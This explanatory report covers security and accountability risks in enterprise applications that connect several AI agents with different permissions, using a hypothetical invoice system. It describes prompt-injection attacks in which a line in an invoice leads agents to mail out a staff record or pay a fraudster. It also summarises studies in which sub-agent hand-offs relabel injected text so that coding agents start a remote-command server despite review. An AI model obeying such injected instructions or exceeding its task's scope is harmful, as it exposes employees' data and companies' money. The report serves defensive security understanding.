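# Risks and accountability in enterprise applications that combine AI agents with different permissions

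## How these applications are built and how permissions work in them

Many companies now run software in which several AI agents share one job. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act and observe the result. One agent may read incoming mail while another searches a database and a third pays bills, and the company gives each its own access to data, money or systems. The agents' combined permissions can let them do harm that the company allowed none of them to do alone. After such harm, it can be hard to establish which agent, person or company is responsible. Understanding both problems requires knowing how the applications work, along with some fairly old ideas from computer security about who may do what.

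### The loop and the orchestrator

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model receives the task as text and produces a plan and a first step, such as a request to look up a supplier. The harness is ordinary software that turns the request into a database query, runs it, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then produces another step, and this loop continues until the task is complete or the harness pauses for a person's approval. The scaffold adds whatever else the loop can draw on, such as a memory store or access to a particular service.

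The model only produces text. The harness accesses a bank account using credentials the company has supplied, so the company can limit an agent's access without changing the model.

When several agents work on one request, an agent called an orchestrator often splits it into subtasks and hands them to specialist agents. A hand-off is the passing of a task, result or message from one agent to another, and a chain is the whole sequence of people, agents and tools through which a request passes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into five layers: the human user, the operator (the organisation that configures the agents and issues their credentials), the orchestrator, the sub-agents under it, and the tools, such as databases and inboxes. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.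 The paper also uses the word for agents and tools, but the narrower sense is more useful for questions of responsibility.

Real systems vary in how much they leave to the orchestrator. In some coding tools, it starts several workers that handle subtasks in parallel. In the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues describe, a router agent instead passes the query, usually with its full context, to one specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and 68 percent of the surveyed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. An orchestrator that plans freely therefore had more autonomy than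 was typical, at least in 2025.

### Why companies mix models

Cost is the most obvious reason to use different models for different agents. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of two agents, a planner that breaks down the task and an executor that carries out the steps with tools. The executor typically cost six times as much per task as the planner because it has to take in the result of every tool call, so most of the savings come from using a cheaper model as the executor. In April 2026, the four commercial models tested ranged in price from $0.40 to $5 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill). Mixed teams matched the best single-model team at a cost per task 1.4 to 12 times lower, and the largest savings came from teams whose executor ran on hardware rented for the purpose.

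Skill is a less dependable reason to mix models. Jiang and colleagues compared each mixed team's accuracy with what the same money would buy without mixing. They estimated this by plotting the two single-model teams by cost and accuracy and drawing a line between them. On software repair, a team with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as planner and the cheap MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above the line, but the same pair scored 8 points below it with the roles swapped. Mixing gained almost nothing on questions about financial documents, because all four models scored about equally well. A company that automates its bookkeeping would presumably mix models mainly to save money.

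Some teams use more than one model only for maintenance reasons. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke workflows built around the old one's behaviour. Other teams paired a language model with a speech model or with one trained for chemistry. In the survey, 59 percent of deployed systems used more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question, and a single agent can use several models.

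Some companies never choose a model because they buy their agents ready-made. A firm that buys a customer-service agent from one supplier and a bookkeeping agent from another ends up with two vendors' models in its systems. Two open standards now make it easier to connect agents to data and to one another. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes the protocol as a standard for two-way connections between AI applications and the data sources they use. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents with one another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it.

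Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, platforms for building and running agents, both support the A2A protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google Cloud offers similar support through its Agent Engine.

It is harder to tell how many companies run linked agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 40 percent of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. But the survey doesn't distinguish companies with one isolated agent from those with several connected agents. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and judged that deliberate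 coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. The Linux Foundation, which hosts A2A, reports that the standard is in production use in supply chains, finance and insurance, and that more than 150 organisations support it. Both accounts may well be right, because an organisation can support a standard without deploying it.

### An invoice application with five agents

Suppose a company uses five agents to process supplier invoices. An accounts clerk starts the run each morning. One agent, the orchestrator, has no access to any data but can call the other four. The inbox agent reads mail from outside the company, the records agent reads supplier and staff records, the payments agent can make payments of up to $10,000 each, and the mail agent can write to anyone. These four agents return their results to the orchestrator and cannot call each other. The finance manager handles payments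 above $10,000.

For example, when a packaging firm sends an invoice for $6,400, the inbox agent opens the message and returns the sender, the amount, the bank account and the name of the employee who placed the order. The orchestrator passes these details to the records agent, which checks that the firm is a known supplier, that the bank account matches the one on file, and that the employee's department buys packaging. If all three checks pass, the orchestrator tells the payments agent to pay, then has the mail agent send the firm a confirmation.

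The company uses a cheap model from vendor B to read and write mail because the volume is high. It uses a stronger model from vendor A for everything else.

| Agent | Read outside mail | Read supplier records | Read staff records | Make payments | Send mail | Call other agents | Model from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | No | No | No | No | No | All four | Vendor A |
| Inbox agent | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Vendor B |
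| Records agent | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Vendor A |
| Payments agent | No | No | No | Up to $10,000 each | No | No | Vendor A |
| Mail agent | No | No | No | No | To anyone | No | Vendor B |

### Permissions, roles and accounts

Every entry in the table that is not a "no" is a permission, an action that the access rules allow an agent to take directly. Computer systems usually store permissions with the thing they protect. The staff database, for example, has an access list of the accounts that may read it, and this list corresponds to one column of the table. Maintaining such lists name by name would be tedious in a company with thousands of employees, so administrators define roles, which are named bundles of permissions such as "accounts clerk". Employees receive the role when they take the job and lose it when they leave.

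A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies used them for decades before they had agents, for example to let a program log in every month and print payslips. Surapani and colleagues point out that the program using a conventional service account is stable and works with resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent selects its tools and takes in untrusted text as it works. The payslip program reads the four or five fields that its programmers specified, but an agent with the same account might read any field the account can access.

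Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the new technology for agents concerns only authentication. For example, version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which let one agent verify another's identity cryptographically. The system must still determine whether the verified agent may see a staff record, and the model's own output cannot settle that. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, which other software has to check against the rules at the moment of each call.

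The rules should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. The invoice application breaks this principle in at least two ordinary ways. The records agent needs an employee's name and department to check an order, but its permission covers the entire staff record, including salary and home address, because the database grants access to the whole record or none of it. The mail agent only needs to email suppliers, but it can email anyone. The available permissions are too coarse to prevent this. As Surapani and colleagues note, a standard permission such as "email.send" does not limit recipient, content or purpose.

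Even a well-chosen permission does not determine which requests the agent uses it for. Most systems today use what security researchers call ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system checks only the program's identity or role. When the records agent requests an employee's file, the database finds the agent's account on the access list and returns the file. The request does not include who wanted the file or which invoice it concerned, so the database would respond the same way if there were no invoice. Desktop computers work similarly. On Windows or Unix, a program normally runs with all the rights of the user who started it, whether it needs them or not.

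### The user's rights or the agent's own

A company can give an agent the permissions of whoever is using it. When a clerk asks a question, the agent presents a credential that lets it act for the clerk, and the database applies the clerk's permissions. One of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had set up its agent's access this way. If the clerk cannot open staff records, neither can the agent while it works for the clerk. But the agent can do everything the clerk can do, which is usually far more than one task requires. Unless the credential also identifies the agent, the log will record steps the clerk never saw under the clerk's name.

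Alternatively, the agent has its own permissions through a service account. The company can then limit the account to the permissions the task requires, and the agent can work when nobody is logged in. But the agent's access no longer depends on who is making the request. In the invoice application, every agent has its own account. The clerk who starts the morning run is not allowed to read staff records, but the records agent is. Its requests to the staff database carry only the agent's account, with nothing to show that a clerk initiated them.

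Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single type of credential is enough. In their view, a sound design combines a credential that identifies the running program with one that ties the request to a user and limits what it may reach, and records how the two came together. They also concede that the industry has no widely adopted vocabulary for stating a task's purpose in a form a database could enforce. For example, OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on a user's behalf, can express that an agent may read files but has no ordinary way to specify that it may read them only to check this week's invoices.

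### Prompt injection

Access rules are designed on the assumption that an agent's instructions come from someone entitled to give them. Prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, undermines that assumption. It is possible because the operator's directions, a clerk's request and the body of a supplier's email all reach the language model as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates instructions the model should follow from material it should only process. An attacker can exploit this without breaking into any system, for example by sending an invoice with a line at the bottom telling the reader to forward the supplier list to a certain address.

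The attempt may fail, since models differ in how readily they follow such lines and vendors train them to resist. Surapani and colleagues nevertheless class prompt injection as a way around authorization, not purely a weakness of models, because the attacker's text ends up steering access that the company granted for another purpose. They single out the inbox as a place where this happens, because an agent has permission to read it and strangers can send instructions through it. In the invoice application, anyone who knows the company's address can put text in front of the inbox agent. A successful injection would not change the permission table, so the inbox agent still could not pay a bill or open a staff record. However, it could return a false summary to the orchestrator, which can call the agents that do these things.

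## What agents can do together that none of them may do alone

The inbox agent can cause more than its row in the permission table shows, because a false summary can prompt other agents to act. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers only what a program may do directly, whereas authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although the access list doesn't mention him.

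The distinction also makes the principle of least privilege ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro point out that it could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The invoice application is fairly close to least permission but far from least authority.

### How far an agent's messages reach

Bob's authority depends on what Alice does, and nobody can fully predict what a language model will do with a message. A cautious calculation assumes the worst, which is that every agent complies with whatever it receives. This is less extreme than it sounds, since Reid and colleagues list the tendency of agents to treat incoming requests as sanctioned among the main risk factors in such systems. Under that assumption, the authority of an agent *a* is:

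authority(*a*) = P(*a*) ∪ P(*b*₁) ∪ P(*b*₂) ∪ … ∪ P(*b*ₙ)

Here P(*a*) is the set of *a*'s own permissions, and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are all the agents that *a*'s messages can reach, directly or through other agents. The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined.

In the invoice application, the orchestrator calls the inbox, records, payments and mail agents, and they return results to it. A result counts as a message because the orchestrator may treat text in it as an instruction. Each of the four agents therefore reaches the orchestrator in one step and the other three in two. Besides permission to call agents, the application has five permissions: reading outside mail, reading supplier records, reading staff records, making payments and sending mail. Every agent has authority over all five, including the orchestrator, which has none of them itself.

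Now suppose the company removes the link between the orchestrator and the mail agent, and the clerk sends the confirmations instead.

| Agent | Own permissions | Authority with all links | Authority without the link to the mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None of the five | All five | All except sending mail |
| Inbox agent | Read outside mail | All five | All except sending mail |
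| Records agent | Read supplier and staff records | All five | All except sending mail |
| Payments agent | Make payments | All five | All except sending mail |
| Mail agent | Send mail | All five | Sending mail only |

No agent can now both obtain a staff record and mail it to someone. Cutting the inbox agent's link would give more protection, because text from strangers could no longer reach any other agent, but the application would have no invoices to process.

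These results are upper limits. Miller and Shapiro call such a limit an arrangement-only bound, because it considers how the permissions are arranged but not how the programs behave. It can show that an action is impossible, but it can't confirm that one is possible. For example, the orchestrator can't send mail through the mail agent without a link to it, but the inbox agent may or may not be able to cause a payment. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later formally defined permission, authority and several such bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited*.

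Knowing how a component behaves can lower the limit. If ordinary code in front of the payments agent rejects every bank account that isn't on file, the company can remove payments to unknown accounts from every agent's authority. A language model's record of rejecting such payments is a weaker reason to do so, because the model may still accept one when it receives a message unlike any before.

Settings in real products can be as misleading as the permission table. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three coding tools, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, under 13 settings, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. OpenCode's Plan setting stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way, but the agent could still run operating-system commands and delegate work to other agents that could run them. It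 could bring about the same 537 outcomes under Plan as under the ordinary Build setting. Gemini's Plan setting removed the ability to run commands, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

### A leak that no review of single agents reveals

Suppose an attacker sends an invoice stating that payment confirmations must include the full staff record of the employee who placed the order. The inbox agent lists this in its summary as a supplier requirement. The orchestrator asks the records agent about the employee, as it does for every invoice. The records agent returns the entire record, because the database can't restrict access to part of one. The orchestrator then has the mail agent send the attacker a message that includes the employee's salary and home address.

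The access rules allow every one of these actions. A reviewer who checks the table one agent at a time will find that the records agent needs staff records to check orders and that the mail agent needs to write to outsiders to confirm payments. No row contains both permissions, so the reviewer isn't prompted to consider what someone could do with the two together.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the same leak in a single agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send outside email, and concludes that checking each action separately is not enough. That agent would at least have both permissions listed in one row, but the combination is harder to spot when the work is divided among several agents.

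Mobile phones had this problem before AI agents did. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two Android apps, one that can read mail credentials and another that can use the internet. Together, the apps can send the credentials to an outsider. The researchers call this collusion and distinguish it from a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of a party that lacks it. The apps or agents don't have to conspire. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) applies the word "collusion" to any agents whose separate powers can combine, including agents that an attacker has compromised or a company has connected carelessly.

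Ji and colleagues propose a stricter standard than the permission table, under which an agent exceeds its privileges whenever it takes an action that the user's request didn't require. Mailing the staff record would clearly violate this standard. But they concede that the required actions are often unknown in advance, which makes the standard easier to apply after a leak than before one.

### Separation of duties

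Companies have long divided sensitive tasks between people so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action, a rule known as separation of duties. For example, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details can't also release a payment to that supplier, so fraud requires two people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the rule to accounting and notes that it appears in modern catalogues of security controls.

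A chain of agents can formally follow this rule and still lose its benefit. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI risk software, describes one agent that drafts payment instructions, another that validates their format and a third that submits validated instructions. Together they can make payments, which none of them was authorized to do.

The vendor has an interest in the problem, but the invoice application has the same weakness. Duties are divided between the records agent, which checks the bank account, and the payments agent, which pays, but the payments agent never sees the result of the check. It receives only an instruction from the orchestrator, which would look the same if the orchestrator had skipped the check or misread the result. The finance manager's control over large payments is also weaker than it appears. The $10,000 limit applies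 to each payment, so the payments agent could settle a $24,000 invoice in three payments of $8,000.

Chen and colleagues provide a way to test whether duties are really separate. For each outcome, they identify the smallest groups of agents, people or both that can bring it about. If a bank's case handler can pay compensation directly, the smallest group has one member, and requiring a payment reviewer's approval raises that to two. In the invoice application, the orchestrator and the payments agent can make a payment by themselves, so the records agent's check is optional.

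The company could make the check necessary by having the payment software require a confirmation, sent directly by the records agent, that states the exact account and amount. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, offers a similar pattern for programs. One party writes a program, another runs it, and the approval between them identifies the program's exact bytes, so nobody can swap in a different program afterwards.

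The test can detect changes that would not show up in a list of possible outcomes. In the two Codex settings that involve approval, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes required a reviewer as well as the assistant. The reviewer was the user in one setting and a second model in the other. Codex's Full Access setting added only two outcomes but removed the reviewer, so the share of outcomes that the assistant could bring about alone rose from 53 to 100 percent. Even so, a required reviewer may be a weak safeguard. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer equally, however careful, and mention that people accept most permission prompts.

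### Whether anyone can check a system in advance

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm can determine if an access right could ever leak. They modelled a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights in the cells. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

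Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They showed how to build a table that imitates any such machine, where rows represent sections of the tape and rights represent the symbols. They chose the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which is impossible.

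According to Miller and Shapiro, the theorem shows only that it is easy to design rules that make a system uncheckable, not that checking access is hopeless, as people often assume. Harrison and colleagues advised researchers to look at restricted or individual cases and solved some themselves. They found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the part of the proof about how hard this case is.

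If commands can't create new rows or columns, an algorithm can also do the check, but it may take impractically long. The problem remains undecidable for monotonic systems, in which commands can add but not delete, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Other rules make checking fast. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

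The invoice application is simpler than any of these systems because its permissions and links stay fixed while it runs. None of its agents can create another agent or give away its access. A computer can therefore calculate reach just by following arrows on a diagram, which is quick even for thousands of agents.

The difficulty returns when the diagram can change. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that agents can discover other agents while they run, so a designer can't set the system's boundary in advance. The A2A protocol's agent cards are partly meant to make this discovery easy. A company can still use the calculation by repeating it before accepting each new agent, permission or link, but a check done only at launch soon goes out of date.

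### Secure parts can make an insecure whole

In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two secure components can produce an insecure system. McCullough used a mathematical definition of security under which users with low clearance can't deduce what users with higher clearance are doing.

American guidance on secure networks from the same period described the related "cascade problem". Suppose one computer is secure enough to keep top-secret data from users cleared only for secret data, and another is secure enough to keep secret data from users cleared only for confidential data. If the two exchange secret data, an attacker who breaks both can move top-secret data down to the confidential level, a wider gap than either computer was built to guard.

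*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents with a small example. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and anyone with both can obtain C, which is forbidden, so two agents that are safe alone are unsafe together. In the invoice application, A would be access to a staff record, B the ability to write to outsiders, and C the disclosure of a staff record to an outsider. If every rule for obtaining a new capability required only one existing capability, combining two safe agents could never be dangerous, because one of them could already reach any forbidden result alone that they could reach together.

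Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's practical contribution is a procedure for checking them. The procedure starts with a list of everything the connected agents can do, applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results to the list, and repeats until the list stops growing. If nothing forbidden is on the list, the combination is safe under those rules. The computation required grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

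Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to recognise a minimal dangerous combination, one that becomes safe if any member is removed. This appears to be a mistake, because running the same procedure on the whole combination, and then again with each member left out in turn, quickly shows whether it is one. Listing all the minimal combinations may still take very long, because there can be a huge number of them.

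Spera also found rules with several conditions in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded agent runs from public test sets. Most such rules are harmless. For example, an agent may need both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary. The figure shows that agents routinely combine capabilities, but not how often the result is dangerous.

The procedure's main weakness is that someone has to write the rules. If nobody at the invoice company thought to write a rule against mailing out staff records, the check would pass. The diagram of links can at least narrow the search. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* shows that agents with no chain of links between them can't combine their powers in this way, so a company can examine each connected group separately.

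Models can also combine their skills, even when permissions aren't involved. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that refuse less often. They gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to the strong model and the easy but harmful part to the weak one. The pair that gained most produced deliberately insecure code in 43 percent of attempts, compared with about 3 percent or less for either model alone. Giving both parts to the same model helped little or not at all, so dividing the task doesn't alone explain the gain.

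Some other pairs gained much less, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The more lasting finding is that the strong model never had to produce anything harmful, so even a thorough test of that model alone would have missed the problem. This matters to a company that mixes models from two vendors, since each vendor's safety tests cover only its own model. The comparison is limited because Jones and colleagues chose the models and divided the tasks themselves, whereas an attacker who only sends invoices would have to get the orchestrator to do this.

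### Where the argument for safety fails

A company that reviews its agents one at a time relies on an argument like this:

1. The company has reviewed every permission of every agent and found it acceptable for the agent to use it.
2. Every agent does only what its permissions allow.
3. Everything the application does consists of actions by its agents.
4. If every action in a sequence is acceptable, the sequence is acceptable.
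5. Therefore, everything the application does is acceptable.

The first three premises can all be true of the invoice application. The company approved the table, the databases and mail servers enforce it, and the application acts only through its agents. Premise 4 is false because reading a staff record and writing to a supplier are each acceptable, but reading the record and then sending it to the supplier is not.

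Least privilege reduces the number of harmful combinations, but it does not make premise 4 true. Narrower access would have prevented this leak. If the records agent could see only names and departments, it would have no salary to pass on. One could therefore argue that premise 1 is the false one, because the company should never have approved access to whole staff records. But some risky permissions are necessary. The records agent has to read suppliers' bank details to check an invoice, and the mail agent has to write to suppliers, so together they could send one supplier's bank details to another.

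The company could instead replace premise 4 with the claim that every sequence its agents can produce is acceptable. The argument would then work, but the company would have to examine sequences as well as permissions.

### Whether agents only inherit old problems

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Much of the evidence fits this view. Harrison and colleagues wrote decades before language models existed, and Android apps could combine permissions as agents can. The overly broad access to staff records would also be a problem if a person had it. Reid and colleagues also think companies can extend some familiar practices to agents, including narrow permissions, separation of duties and audit trails.

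However, the links in the invoice application are new. Before the company installed it, a staff record could reach a supplier only through an employee. A clerk who received an invoice asking for a colleague's salary would probably refuse or ask a manager, which kept the supplier's actual authority well below the theoretical limit. When the company replaces the clerk with agents that tend to treat requests as approved, it raises that authority without changing any permissions on the staff database. Cosgrove's claim is therefore plausible for permissions but not for authority.

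Reid and colleagues add that a failure can spread through connected agents faster than a person can intervene. They also argue that some failures don't break down into the failures of individual agents, so a company has to govern the whole system.

### Whether splitting access is still safer

When agents can combine their permissions, splitting access among five of them may be no safer than giving it all to one. In the reach calculation, no agent's authority can exceed the group's combined permissions, so splitting access can't give any agent more authority than a single agent with full access would have. But it may not give them less either, since with all links in place, each of the five invoice agents has the same authority as the single agent.

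Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the coding tools. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant to search code, yet it could bring about all 537 possible outcomes by itself. Each additional assistant in Codex had as much authority as the main one. They call this replication because the new agent can do the same things independently. Adding such agents gives an attacker more targets without requiring the agents to cooperate.

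Other agents in the same study had much less authority. Gemini's Investigator could bring about only outcomes that involved reading, and Gemini's help agent could bring about none of the 599 outcomes. An added agent can also provide a real check. Gemini's optional Model Review kept every outcome possible but made a second model's approval necessary for nearly all of them. The average number of participants required under the default setting rose from 1.86 to 2.84.

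Splitting access has some value even when every link between the agents stays in place. An injected instruction has to pass through several agents, any of which might reject it. A thief who steals only the mail agent's password can send mail but can't log in to the staff database. But the invoice company uses its cheaper model to read mail from strangers, and a single agent running on the stronger model might resist injected instructions better.

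The larger benefit of separate agents is that the company can remove the links between them. If the orchestrator cannot call the mail agent, an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot make the application mail out a staff record. A single agent that can both read staff records and send mail has no such link to remove, so the company would have to rely on the model's judgement or on a filter that inspects every outgoing message.

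## The confused deputy, an agent that uses its access for the wrong party

When the staff record leaked, the records agent was doing what the company built it to do. But the request began with an outsider who had no right to see any staff record, and the agent received no information showing this. The agent was therefore a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access for a party that lacks it.

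### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper in which the systems designer Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It stored them in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write in that directory.

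Tymshare kept its billing file in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no good candidate. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its licence. A check for the directory's name would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to put output there, and a check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy thinks the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, but no way to specify which to use when it opened a file.

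Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's authority, so an attempt to open the billing file would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and permit its use. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

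The invoice application resembles Tymshare's system before the repair. The orchestrator sends the records agent an employee's name, much as the customer sent the compiler a file name. The database checks only the account of the agent that makes the request.

### When an agent counts as a confused deputy

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the problem as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y, and (x, y) ∉ R means that x may not. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when:

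(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee cannot access the personnel database, but the agent can, for administrative work, and it answers. The same could happen in the invoice application without any outsider. A clerk could ask the orchestrator for a colleague's home address, and the records agent would supply it.

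Much depends on who counts as the requester. Siu and colleagues use the person who is logged in, which suits the salary example. In the leak to the supplier, however, the person logged in is a clerk who only wanted the invoices paid. The attacker who asked for the staff record has no account at all. A more general condition replaces the user with the requester, meaning whoever's instruction led the agent to act:

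(requester, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

The two conditions agree as long as every instruction comes from the user.

### Injection, impersonation and pooled rights

Prompt injection often produces a confused deputy, but each can occur without the other. When the clerk asks for a colleague's address, the agent can misuse its access without any injected instructions. Conversely, a line in an invoice might make the inbox agent describe a routine bill as urgent. This would be prompt injection, but the agent would not have used any access that whoever wrote the line lacked.

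Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from a source the system hasn't authenticated and causes an action that doesn't serve the user's task. If a user asks a cooking agent to follow an online recipe, the recipe's oven temperature is an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the task, so it isn't an injection.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security gaps in multi-agent systems, lists the theft and reuse of credentials as a separate threat from the confused deputy. A thief who copies the payments agent's credential can impersonate the agent and pay bills without involving it, and the log will then show the wrong actor. With a confused deputy, the log correctly shows that the agent acted using its own credential, but the agent acted for the wrong party. Better authentication can stop the thief, but it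 can't stop a genuine agent from following a bad instruction.

An agent can be a confused deputy without combining its rights with those of other agents. Suppose a false invoice leads the orchestrator to have the payments agent pay a fraudster. The payments agent is a confused deputy, and its own permission is enough to move the money. Rights can also combine without a confused deputy. A manager may be entitled to read staff records and to write to suppliers, yet have no right to send the records to the suppliers. The leak of the staff record involves both a confused deputy and combined rights.

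### Why language models are prone to it

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between an agent and a deputy like Hardy's compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, while an agent acts on the output of a probabilistic model that responds to everything in its prompt. Authority in an agent system is spread across people, operators, agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, so a security check may have no explicit command to examine.

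In a case close to the invoice application, a user authorizes an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own assignment was read-only. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The service can verify who is calling, but it can't determine that a stranger's email prompted the call.

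Reid and colleagues describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to it. This is possible only where agents can create other agents, which the invoice application doesn't allow.

### How a hand-off erases an instruction's origin

Model vendors try to separate instructions from the material a model works on. The harness labels each piece of text the model receives, usually as a system message if it comes from the operator, a user message if it is a person's request, and a tool result if it comes from a file, web page or database. Vendors train models to give system and user messages more weight and to treat instructions in tool results as untrusted, but this protection works only if the labels are correct.

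*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a hand-off between agents can make message labels wrong. When a main agent gives a task to a sub-agent, the harness starts a new conversation and enters the task as a user message. Text that the main agent read in a stranger's file, as a tool result, can therefore reach the sub-agent labelled as a human request. The paper ranks the levels as tool < user < system and calls it an escalation when text appears at a higher level than where it first entered.

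In one test, a file from an attacker contained instructions for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a server that would let others run commands on the machine. The main agent inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused. When the file's instructions led the main agent to delegate the job to a sub-agent running the same model, the sub-agent started the server. With automatic permission review switched on, another model judged risky actions by reading the conversation. It rated this action as high-risk but approved it because, in the conversation, the user appeared to have explicitly requested it.

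The full study covered six coding tools and 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a service key or deleting a database. Three established injection methods, with up to ten attempts for each, achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Their best result was seven of the 13, on Gemini CLI. When the attack went through a sub-agent, it achieved all 13 goals on all six tools, even with automatic review on the three tools that offer it.

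The attack's success rate per attempt ranged from 32 percent on Claude Code to 100 percent on Codex. Most failures happened before the harmful text reached a sub-agent as a user message. Attempts that got that far succeeded 97 percent of the time on average. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were recent when the study appeared in August 2026.

These figures apply to a determined attacker who controls files in the project and adapts the method to the tool. The label alone also doesn't determine whether an agent complies. In a further experiment, the researchers planted harmful instructions in a sub-agent's system message, the highest level. Claude Code still refused all 13 goals when the harmful code was visible, but carried out all 13 when the code was in a separate file.

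An instruction's origin can also be lost when an agent that works for a long time summarizes its history to save space. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested whether coding agents obey such instructions. The researchers planted a rule against editing a certain folder, gave the resulting summary to a fresh agent, and assigned it a task that required editing a file there. In 48 trials per condition, the agent avoided the file 98 percent of the time when the user had set the rule, 92 percent when the rule came from a tool's output, and 6 percent when there was no rule. A reviewing agent that obeyed such a rule would skip whatever an attacker had hidden in the folder.

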